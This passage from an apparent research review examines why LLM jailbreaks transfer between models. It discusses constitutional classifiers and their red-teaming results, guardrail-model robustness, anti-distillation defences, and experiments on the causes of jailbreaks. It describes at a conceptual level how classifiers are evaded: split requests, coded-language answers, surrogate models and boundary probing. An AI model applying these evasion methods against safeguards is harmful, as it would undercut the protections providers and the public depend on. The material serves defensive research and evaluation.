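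The input classifier checks the user's request. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, estimating after each token the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. The user keeps whatever has already appeared, so the classifier has to flag a harmful answer early. During testing, a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after an answer was flagged, so one tester at first appeared to have beaten the classifiers.

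Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the system and offered up to \$15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that works on nearly every question in a subject. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They submitted 113 reports, and in none of them had they obtained answers to all ten questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. But that version of the system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical as a product.

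A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues tested it with automated jailbreaks instead of human red-teamers, so the impressive red-teaming result and the low false-alarm rate come from different versions.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, came closer to getting both at once.

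| System | Ordinary traffic refused or flagged | Human red-teaming | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | About 44% | About 4,720 hours | No report answered all ten questions at half detail |
| Improved version, 2025 | 0.38 points more than without it | None aimed at it | Automated jailbreaks worked less than 5% of the time, against 86% without classifiers |
| New system, 2026 | 0.05% | Over 1,700 hours | No attack answered all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model |

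Cunningham and colleagues began by attacking the older design and found two weaknesses. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless separately, or get the model to answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the request. The output classifier could miss the coded language because it checked the answer without the request. The researchers replaced the input classifier with one that evaluates the request and the answer together.

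The older design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts, and the new classifier had 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. These counts are small enough that if both designs were equally weak and attempts were independent, the new classifier would still have two or fewer failures about a quarter of the time. The time testers took to find a universal jailbreak is somewhat better evidence. They took an average of 27 hours for the four found against the older design, and 100 hours for the only one found against the new classifier.

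Running a large classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so the final system screens everything with a lighter check and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. It uses about a fortieth of the compute of the single classifier that reads both sides of an exchange. When paid testers attacked an earlier two-stage version, none found an attack that got fully detailed answers to every question. Experts outside the bounty programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. So when a bounty programme finds no universal jailbreak, that is weaker evidence of robustness than you would expect from the hours of testing.

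### A classifier is a trained model too

The objection from symmetry is that a classifier also has weights and representations, so premises 1 to 4 may apply to it. An outsider could train a substitute for the classifier, look for inputs that the substitute misjudges and send those to the protected system.

Sharma and colleagues made the prototype classifiers by fine-tuning Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model the classifiers guarded. If the classifiers and the model still represented text in similar ways after fine-tuning, any training that brought a substitute closer to the model would also bring it closer to the classifiers. Later versions used smaller Claude models as classifiers, which may still be closely related to the model they protect.

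In the 2026 system, part of the guardrail reads the protected model's own internal activity. This part is a probe, a very small classifier that computes

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the model's activity at token $t$, $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. This has the same form as the simplified refusal rule from the discussion of flawed representations, so a probe can detect harm only if the activity contains some information about it.

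On a fixed set of jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues found that probes did about as well as small separate classifiers, with almost no extra computation. For those jailbreaks, the model's activations therefore contained a signal of harm that did not lead it to refuse. This fits better with the idea that jailbreaks override refusal than with the idea that the model lacks information about the harm. However, the probe also reads activations while the model is writing its answer, when harm may be much easier to detect than in the disguised request.

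A probe also lacks some of the separation that Angell and colleagues valued, because it depends on one model's internal activity. A developer therefore has to train a new probe whenever the model changes much.

### How far the replies go

One reply is that a classifier returns very little to imitate. The user learns only whether the system blocked the exchange, and with ordinary requests the answer is nearly always no. If a fraction $f$ of requests trigger a block, each verdict carries on average at most

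$$H = -f\log_2 f - (1-f)\log_2(1-f)$$

bits of information. At the 2026 system's rate of 0.05%, that is about 0.006 bits. The 52,000 harmless instructions in the June experiment would produce around 26 blocks and reveal at most about 320 bits about the classifier, which is as much data as 40 typed characters. The same instructions produced 52,000 full answers from the model. Benign distillation is therefore a poor way to copy a classifier.

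An attacker can learn far more by sending requests close to the boundary between allowed and forbidden. Papernot's team built substitutes for image classifiers from labels alone, and a guardrail's decision to block a request is also a label. Javaheri and colleagues mention a newer attack by Davies and colleagues that automatically finds jailbreaks for closed models by sending many queries. An attacker who probes the target this way gives up the main advantage of using a surrogate, which is that the target receives no suspicious requests until the end.

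An outsider may also be able to build a substitute classifier without any queries. Sharma and colleagues published their constitutions and the outline of their training method, though they held back some details for security. An outsider could write similar examples and train a similar classifier. Neither Anthropic team reports how well attacks on such a substitute transfer to the real classifier, which is the experiment needed to test the symmetry objection.

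A provider can also replace a classifier quickly, by editing the constitution, generating new examples and training a new classifier without changing the model it protects. An attack prepared against the old classifier may then fail. How much this helps depends on how different the new classifier is. If the provider fine-tunes it from the same base model on mostly the same examples, it may miss many of the same attacks, for the same reason that Angell and colleagues expect similar models to share jailbreaks.

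The last reply is that an attack has to pass both layers. Suppose 15% of the jailbreaks found on a substitute model would work on the target model alone, and a classifier misses 5% of them. If the two layers fail independently, 0.75% of the jailbreaks get through. If every jailbreak that gets past the classifier also works on the model, 5% get through. The second layer therefore helps more when the two layers fail on different attacks, which is a reason not to build the guard from the model it protects. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and separate classifiers pick up partly different signals, so they combined the two.

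Disguising a request and its answer well enough to pass a classifier can also make the answer worse, and so less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions under two attacks of the kind that got past the older design. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The large difference between the two suggests, as they point out, that someone could probably find a disguise that lowers accuracy less.

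An output classifier adds a difficulty that the June experiments did not include. Angell and colleagues' attacker controls the request, but the model writes the answer. To get past the classifier, the attacker needs a request that makes the model give harmful help that looks harmless. A substitute for the model would not be enough on its own to prepare such an attack.

These replies suggest that attacking through a surrogate is much harder against a closed model with a separate classifier than against the model alone, though they don't show that the classifier is immune. None of them depends on the classifier having better representations.

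### Guardrail models on unfamiliar prompts

Classifiers can also fail without distillation. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten downloadable guardrail models from organizations including Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba. The test used 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones, most of which presented a harmful aim as business, research or some other legitimate purpose.

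| Guardrail model | Public prompts judged correctly | New prompts judged correctly | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, against 7% of the new ones, so the two sets differ in more than familiarity. A guardrail that allowed everything would score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, and would seem to generalise badly even though it had recognised nothing in either.

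Young's separate scores for harmful and harmless prompts allow a rough correction for this. Qwen3Guard recognised about 90% of the harmful public prompts and about 30% of the harmful new ones, so its large drop is real. ShieldGemma 9B recognised about a third of the harmful public prompts and about a quarter of the new ones, a much smaller fall than 27.8 points. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, which had the smallest drop, was mediocre on both sets.

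Young suspects that some models were trained on the public prompts, but says the test cannot prove it. There were also few new prompts, and some contained nothing openly harmful, so whether a guardrail should block them depends on who is asking. Young left out commercial classifiers such as Anthropic's because the providers' terms restrict this kind of testing.

Even so, the generalisation account of jailbreaks would predict Qwen3Guard's result, and putting the guardrail outside the model did not solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues tried to reduce it by training classifiers on widely varied examples, then tested them on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques excluded from training. They found that larger classifiers and more data generally helped, but in two of the families Young tested, the smaller guardrail beat the larger one.

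Two of the guardrails Young tested also weaken the claim that a classifier has only one job. Nemotron Safety 8B wrote a helpful reply instead of classifying in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B did so in 11.1%. Some of these replies contained the harmful material that the models were supposed to detect. Young suggests this probably happened because both models started out as general assistants and later training did not fully override this. Users would not normally see a guardrail's output, so the practical danger is mostly that the system gets no usable verdict. But a classifier fine-tuned from a chat model can apparently inherit the conflict between helping and protecting.

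### Making distillation harder

Providers can also try to prevent anyone from training a useful student. They look for suspicious accounts, hide the model's reasoning, or alter its answers so that a student learns less from them.

Account detection works best against bulk copying. Maldonado's *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation* attributes the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 to roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week over unauthorised distillation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

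A provider can detect extraction even when each user makes few attempts. The July campaign against OpenAI's hidden reasoning, described earlier, averaged about four extraction attempts per user, but OpenAI could still connect them because they followed a recognisable pattern. Tom's Hardware reports that the company had stopped the campaign by 28 July, four days after its first large spike.

OpenAI has since made hidden reasoning much harder to extract. It tested this with automated attackers that adapted to the system's responses. It reported that attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. These results combine six attacking models, according to *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, an article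 on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

For the new safeguards, OpenAI trained the model to refuse extraction requests, added classifiers on inputs and outputs, and tied each piece of hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. It changed the model and the safeguards at the same time, so the figures don't show which measure contributed most to the improvement. Collecting exact reasoning in bulk is now much harder. If the rates apply to each attempt, gathering 10,000 pieces of earlier reasoning would have taken about 18,500 attempts before and would take five million now.

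But an attacker may not need the exact reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues found that, after reinforcement learning, students trained on approximate reconstructions of the reasoning did as well as students trained on the full reasoning. The reconstructions were made from the summaries that providers show to users. The students had at most 3 billion weights and the tests covered only mathematics, so full reasoning could keep an advantage for larger models or other skills. OpenAI's measures leave the summaries visible, so they do not address this route.

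Altering the answers themselves is a more direct defence. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), by Savani and colleagues, proposes changing how the teacher picks its tokens. In simplified form, the new probability of a token $y$ is

$$p'(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{\lambda d(y)}$$

where $p(y)$ is the teacher's usual probability, $d(y)$ estimates how much the token would harm a student trained on it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30%, only the second would harm a student, and $\lambda d$ for it is 0.5. Its probability rises to about 41%. The method estimates $d$ with a stand-in student, since the provider doesn't know which model the attacker will train.

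In a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a developer of *Antidistillation Sampling* described a setting in which the teacher kept 80% accuracy while the student's accuracy fell from 62% to about 45%. The speaker expected that people could find ways around the method.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim about a defence means nothing unless it specifies how many queries the attacker can send, how many different prompts they have, and what the provider's interface lets them do. Earlier tests assumed an attacker who asks each question once and trains on the unedited answers. Simple cleaning of the collected text recovered much of the accuracy the student model had lost to the defence. With twice as many queries, the student recovered almost all of it at the defence's three weakest settings, and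 one extra interface option extended this to stronger settings.

Their argument for allowing extra queries is hard to rebut. A defence that makes the teacher wrong more often forces honest users to ask again. If a teacher is right 70% of the time, independently on each try, a user needs 1/0.7, or about 1.4, tries on average to get a right answer. A provider therefore has to allow an attacker at least that many tries per question.

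*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result by treating the problem as a contest between a teacher that must stay useful and a student that adapts. The student gives more weight to the answers that seem most worth learning from, and Libon and colleagues report that existing defences worked much less well against it.

Further training also weakens defences that alter a model's answers. Javaheri and colleagues distilled small students from teachers whose accuracy the defence had cut by 10%, 30% or 86% relative to normal. After reinforcement learning, students of the first two teachers did almost as well as a student of the unaltered one. The third teacher's student still did worse, but only because that teacher had become very bad. They think providers would not accept even a 10% loss.

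### Why ordinary questions get through

None of these defences looks likely to stop benign distillation. At the rate per account in the campaign Anthropic reported, an attacker would need about 78 accounts to collect 52,000 answers, and the questions would share no purpose that a detector could spot. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs it learns from. Limits on volume therefore hinder an attacker who wants a capable copy more than one who only needs a substitute model for finding jailbreaks.

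Hiding the reasoning does not help either, because the students in the June experiments learned from answers alone. Altering the answers might help, but the researchers designed the altered answers to make a student worse at a task such as mathematics, and measured success that way. A student could be bad at mathematics and still come to represent text more like its teacher does. Testing this would require repeating the June distillation with altered answers and measuring whether jailbreaks still transferred better.

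Refusing whole subjects works in some cases. Javaheri and colleagues cite a report that Anthropic's restrictions on cybersecurity questions defeated a rival's attempt to copy those skills from Claude Fable 5. But a provider cannot refuse ordinary instructions. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that providers look for patterns across many related requests instead of judging each one separately. However, current systems seem to catch campaigns only after they have happened, and attackers spread their requests over many accounts.

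The provider's best chance to catch the attack comes later, when the attacker stops asking ordinary questions and sends the finished jailbreaks. These requests are suspicious, a classifier can check both them and the answers, and each blocked attempt gives the provider a reason to look at the account.

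## Experiments that would separate the two explanations

A provider can watch for suspicious requests without knowing why jailbreaks work, but whether it should invest in stronger safety training depends on whether jailbreaks come from gaps in the training or from how the model represents text. Most existing experimental results fit both explanations. A few experiments would separate them better, and researchers have already done part of the work for most of these.

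### What each explanation predicts

If poor generalisation is the cause, a model's weak points depend on what its safety training covered. If flawed representations are the cause, the weak points depend mostly on pretraining, which does the most to shape how a model represents text.

| Experiment | If safety training generalises poorly | If representations are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Give copies of one pretrained model different safety training | The copies fall to different jailbreaks | The copies fall to the same jailbreaks |
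| Distil a student on harmless answers from different teachers | The student's weak points do not depend on its teacher | The student picks up its own teacher's weak points |
| Widen safety training in steps | Transferred jailbreaks fall towards zero | They fall and then level off, unless the model also refuses more harmless requests |
| Change a model's representations without new safety examples | Transfer stays the same | Transfer falls |

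Some of these results would be easier to explain away than others. If a student picked up its own teacher's weak points, the generalisation account could still be right, because the student might have learned its teacher's cautious habits by ordinary imitation. The representation account could still be right if changing a model's representations left transfer unchanged, because the change might have missed the part that jailbreaks exploit.

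Experiments that vary safety training could test both explanations. If copies of one pretrained model became vulnerable to quite different jailbreaks after different safety training, that would be strong evidence against the representation account. The generalisation account would be similarly weakened if some jailbreaks still transferred after very broad safety training. Both accounts may be partly right, so it is more useful to measure how much each contributes than to choose between them.

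### Crossing pretrained models with safety training

Researchers could take two pretrained models and two sets of safety examples, train all four combinations several times each, and test every trained model on the same list of jailbreaks. For each pair of trained models, they would then correlate the jailbreaks' success rates on one with their success rates on the other. A correlation of 1 means the jailbreaks rank in the same order on both models, and 0 means the two sets of success rates are unrelated. Unlike a success rate, the correlation does not rise just because one model is weak against every jailbreak.

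All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Invented pattern | Pretrained model | Same safety examples | Different safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation account | Same | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Generalisation account | Different | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Representation account | Same | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Representation account | Different | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Mixed | Same | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Mixed | Different | 0.60 | 0.30 |

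In the generalisation pattern, sharing safety examples adds 0.55 to the correlation and sharing a pretrained model adds 0.05. The representation pattern reverses these figures, and in the mixed pattern each adds 0.30.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used this design to study cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. They trained each of two pretrained models on each of two sets of instruction data, using three random seeds, and described the patterns that could result, including a mixed one. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The relative influence of pretraining and instruction data could easily differ for jailbreaks, because developers write safety examples specifically to stop harmful answers but do not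 usually write instruction data to remove cognitive biases.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to the jailbreak version. The researchers used billion-weight models from three separate pretraining runs on the same data. They gave each model safety training with a standard public set of examples, then repeated this with a replacement set from other public sources. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the researchers correlated how often the models failed to refuse.

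| Jailbreak prompts | Pretraining run | Same safety examples | Different safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,212 | Same | 0.985 | 0.558 |
| All 3,212 | Different | 0.814 | 0.470 |
| 2,000 from WildJailbreak | Same | 0.987 | 0.390 |
| 2,000 from WildJailbreak | Different | 0.854 | 0.339 |
| 1,212 from human-written templates | Same | 0.983 | 0.821 |
| 1,212 from human-written templates | Different | 0.773 | 0.684 |

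Over all the prompts, sharing safety examples raised the correlation about three times as much as sharing a pretraining run, which looks like the generalisation pattern. This result comes almost entirely from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks. The standard safety examples included training prompts from that collection, and the replacement set did not. On the human-written templates, the pretraining run mattered slightly more than the safety examples. So safety training seems to determine which jailbreaks work when it directly covers that kind of jailbreak, and the pretrained model seems to matter more for other kinds.

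Before running this test, Chang and colleagues recorded a prediction that models sharing only a pretraining run would correlate at more than 0.811, the average for models that shared pretraining data and safety examples but not a run. They correlated at 0.558, and Chang and colleagues now limit their claim about pretraining to models with the same safety training.

The test covers only three small pretrained models and one replacement set, and a later stage of post-training stayed the same throughout. It also counts any failure to refuse as a successful jailbreak. After the researchers audited the results, the average success rate across their main set of 150 models fell from 53% to 28%, because the automatic judge had missed many refusals.

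The main experiment complicates the representation account, because the Platonic representation hypothesis would lead us to expect models trained on the same data to represent text in much the same way. With the safety examples fixed, models from the same pretraining run correlated at 0.984. A new run on the same data lowered this to 0.811, and different data lowered it only a little further, to 0.779. Even with the same data and the same random seed, a repeated run gave only 0.844.

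Refusal directions from different runs were almost at right angles, so one run's direction did nothing in another run's model. After the researchers rotated one model's representations to line up with the other's, the borrowed direction removed refusal about 90% as well, on average, as the model's own direction. These models therefore seem to organise refusal in similar ways but still be vulnerable to noticeably different jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues have published their models' weights, so anyone could calculate the shared-neighbour measure for them and test whether it predicts which pairs agree.

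### From a released model to its descendants

*One Leak Away* tested whether jailbreaks found on a released model still work after a company fine-tunes that model for its own use. The researchers fine-tuned each of eight released chat models on five ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and coding, then searched for jailbreaks using only the original "parent" models. A standard automated search found jailbreaks that worked on both the parent and a fine-tuned descendant for about 22% of harmful requests, averaged over the eight parents. The same search run directly on the descendants, with full access to their weights, succeeded for about 50%.

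An attack guided by probes that predict transfer raised the figure to about 76% without access to the descendants. The probes were still about 75% accurate on a model fine-tuned for mathematics, even when trained only on models fine-tuned for other tasks.

This is strong evidence that descendants inherit jailbreaks, but it covers only one cell of the two-by-two table, because each descendant shared both its parent's pretraining and its parent's safety training. To separate their effects, the researchers would have to start from the pretrained model before any safety training and give its descendants different safety examples.

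*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* offers a weaker hint from 16 models that combine an image component with a language model. Text jailbreaks seemed to transfer better between models built on the same language model, while sharing an image component made little or no difference. Again, models built on the same language model may also share any safety training it received.

### Repeating benign distillation with another teacher

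In the June experiments, each student learned from only one teacher. A better design would train two identical copies of the student, one on harmless answers from teacher A and the other on harmless answers from teacher B, with the same refusals mixed into both sets. A third copy, trained on the student's own harmless answers, would show what the extra training does without a teacher.

The researchers would choose the jailbreaks before any distillation and score every one of them on every model. Distillation then could not change which jailbreaks count, which was the selection problem with the June measure. Let $R_{AB}$ be the AUROC when the student taught by A ranks the jailbreaks for target B, and define the other three combinations in the same way. The gain that depends on having the right teacher is

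$$D = (R_{AA} - R_{AB}) - (R_{BA} - R_{BB})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student taught by A scores 0.80 on A and 0.72 on B, while the student taught by B scores 0.73 on A and 0.79 on B. Then $D$ is 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14. If distillation only made every student more cautious, both students' scores would change by similar amounts on both targets, and $D$ would be close to zero. Any general difference in how easy A and B are to predict also cancels out in $D$.

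The researchers could search for jailbreaks with equal effort on each student and count how many of them work on A and on B, including those that were weak on the student. This would measure what an attacker gains by searching on the distilled student, which a fixed list cannot show.

Konig and colleagues, who distilled models with weakened refusals, provide a good pattern for the control. They kept only the prompts to which both the altered and the unaltered teacher gave usable answers, so the two students' training data differed only in the teacher's answers. They did not apply this control to distillation between model families.

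If $D$ were clearly positive, researchers would still need to find out what transferred the weak points. At Angell's talk, someone suggested tracing which training examples had made the Qwen student resist the persona jailbreak, and Angell agreed this would be interesting. Ordinary imitation would explain the effect if most of it came from answers containing warnings or hedges, while the representation account would be more plausible if recipes and travel advice contributed equally.

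### Widening safety training in steps

The most direct test of premise 5 is to strengthen a target model repeatedly and attack each version through a new student model. At each step, the developer would add another kind of disguised request to the safety training and keep several kinds back for testing. The researchers would then distil a student from the strengthened target, find jailbreaks that work on the student, and try them on the target.

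One can describe the share of transferred jailbreaks that work after $k$ steps as

$$r(k) = f + (r_0 - f)\,e^{-k/c}$$

where $r_0$ is the share at the start, $c$ sets how slowly it falls, and $f$ is the floor at which it levels off. The generalisation account predicts a floor near zero, and premise 5 requires one well above it. The table uses invented values, with a starting share of 30%.

| Steps of extra safety training | No floor, $c = 2$ | Floor of 10%, $c = 2$ | No floor, slower fall ($c = 3.7$) |
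|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 11% | 17% | 17% |
| 4 | 4% | 13% | 10% |
| 8 | 0.5% | 10% | 3% |

After two steps, a slow fall towards zero looks exactly like a faster fall towards a floor of 10%. The difference becomes clear only after about eight steps, so an experiment that compares one ordinary model with one strengthened model cannot distinguish the two explanations. The developer also has to track how many harmless requests each version refuses, since a model that refuses nearly everything would reach zero under either explanation.

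Chang and colleagues replaced the standard set of safety examples with another that also contained 52,123 refusals of harmful requests. Models trained on the replacement set failed to refuse 25% of the time, compared with 49% for the standard set. What the examples cover, or how they are written, therefore matters as well as how many there are. But this single swap does not show what happens as coverage grows.

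The generalisation account needs an independent measure of unfamiliarity, and *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers one. The researchers had a language model reword phrases from the safety training at three levels. The first mostly changes the wording and keeps the important details, the second drops some of the conditions, and the third reduces the phrase to a general aim and leaves out several of its objects and events.

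They used this method to study why models refuse harmless requests. It could also produce harmful requests whose distance from the training examples is known before the model is tested on them. If generalisation is the problem, refusals should weaken steadily with distance, and each time the training is broadened, the model should start to fail at a greater distance. If the model still failed at short distances after more training, that would be evidence for the representation account.

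### Changing representations without new safety examples

Circuit breakers and the training that Wertheizer and colleagues tested both change how a model represents harmful text. Both methods also train the model on harmful text, which gives it extra information about what counts as harmful. If transfer falls afterwards, the cause could be either the changed representations or the extra safety examples.

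A cleaner experiment would change the representations using only harmless text. Researchers could train one copy of a target to be less similar to a particular source model, and a second copy to change by the same amount while staying as similar to the source as before. If jailbreaks from that source worked less well on the first copy than on the second, that would show that similarity itself matters. Both copies would have to keep their general ability and their refusals of plain harmful requests. They would also have to understand harmless requests disguised the way the jailbreaks are, because a model that no longer understands a disguise will resist it for reasons unrelated to safety.

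*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* proves that rearranging a model's representations without changing any of its answers cannot affect text jailbreaks. A null result from such a change would therefore not show whether representations matter. The training in this experiment has to leave the model free to answer jailbreaks differently, even while the researchers hold its other behaviour steady.

*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) takes a related approach by changing a trait other than refusal. Its hypothesis is that some harmful answers come from a general tendency to accommodate the user, and not only from missing refusal examples. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to reduce sycophancy, then tested the model on the same harmful requests with and without a fixed ending that urged it to comply. They found that lower sycophancy does not by itself establish better safety, and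 they say the hypothesis still needs testing. The study concerns pressure from a user, so it does not show whether jailbreaks from another model would transfer less.

### How many responses, and how many models

Any of these experiments could miss rare failures. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability $p$ each time, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ responses is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

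If a model fails once in 10,000 responses on average, sampling ten responses gives a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, and sampling 10,000 gives a 63% chance. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 responses, or roughly $3/p$ for a failure rate of $p$. Ten refusals in a row are weak evidence of safety, because a model that fails 26% of the time would still produce such a run about one time in twenty.

Collecting 30,000 responses to each of the 10,329 inputs in the June study would mean about 310 million responses per model. In the talk, Angell described a cheaper method. The researchers make a second version of the model with partly weakened refusals, so that it gives harmful answers often, and then correct for how much more likely those answers have become:

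$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(r_i)\,\frac{P(r_i)}{Q(r_i)}$$

Each response $r_i$ comes from the weakened model, and $h$ is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if not. $P$ is the probability that the original model would write that response, and $Q$ is the probability that the weakened one would. Suppose 100 of 500 responses are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely than the weakened one to write each of them. The estimate is then (100/2,000)/500, or one in 10,000.

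Angell showed that this method could use 5% as many samples to estimate failure rates that ordinary sampling needs 10,000 responses per request to measure. It works only if the weakened version gives the same sorts of harmful answers as the original would, since the estimate misses any that the weakened version never produces. It also requires access to the model's weights.

The judge has to be very accurate too. A judge that wrongly labels one harmless response in 1,000 as harmful would raise about 30 false alarms in 30,000 responses, where only three real failures are expected, so people would have to check every response it flagged.

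More responses and more prompts only describe the same models more precisely. The claim about representations concerns models in general, so its evidence grows with the number of independently trained models. Chang and colleagues' measurements show how large the difference is. They estimated the average vulnerability of models trained on a given dataset, for which the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n_B\, n_P}}$$

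Here $n_B$ is the number of pretraining runs and $n_P$ is the number of times the researchers repeat the safety training on each. The variation between pretraining runs, $\sigma_B$, was 2.7 percentage points, and the variation between repeats of the safety training, $\sigma_P$, was 2.1. The noise from collecting only 20 responses per prompt was 0.15 percentage points.

The standard error was 3.4 points with one model and 2.0 with three pretraining runs. By the same formula, reaching one point would take 12 runs. Repeating the safety training on a single pretraining run could never bring the error below 2.7 points. Ranking two datasets by testing one model from each gave the opposite order from the full set of models 23% of the time.

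In Angell and colleagues' distillation experiments, transfer rose in all three teacher-student pairs. If a rise and a fall were equally likely in each pair, all three would rise one time in eight. With five pairs, all would rise one time in 32, so testing even two more pairs would help.

### Tests on closed models

Only the developer of a leading closed model can run most of these experiments on it. An outsider can distil a student from the model's harmless answers, but cannot switch off the classifiers around the model, measure how similar it is to the student or see which requests its safety training covered. The developer may also have kept several versions of one pretrained model with different safety training, which would provide half of the two-by-two design with little extra work.

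The other half, separate pretraining runs, takes a lot of computing. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which each pretraining run of a model with 7 billion weights took about 15,000 hours on a data-centre graphics chip, and leading models are much larger. So a developer would probably have to vary the safety training on its large models and study separate pretraining runs on small ones.

OpenAI's November experiment on hidden reasoning shows that a developer can test a defence by distilling students from its own model. An equivalent test of the surrogate route would compare jailbreaks found on an ordinary downloadable model, a student distilled from the target and a student distilled from another company's model. It would measure how often the jailbreaks work on the target with the classifiers on and off, because the June argument concerns the guardrail in the weights, while customers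 use the whole system.

Such a test would produce a list of working jailbreaks for a product in daily use, so the developer would have to restrict access to them and publish only success rates, the number of attempts and the similarity scores. Because the developer would also have an interest in the result, an outside group could record the predictions in advance, as Chang and colleagues did for their own experiments. The group could also keep the fixed list of jailbreaks and run the final test, so that the developer could not train its model against the list beforehand.
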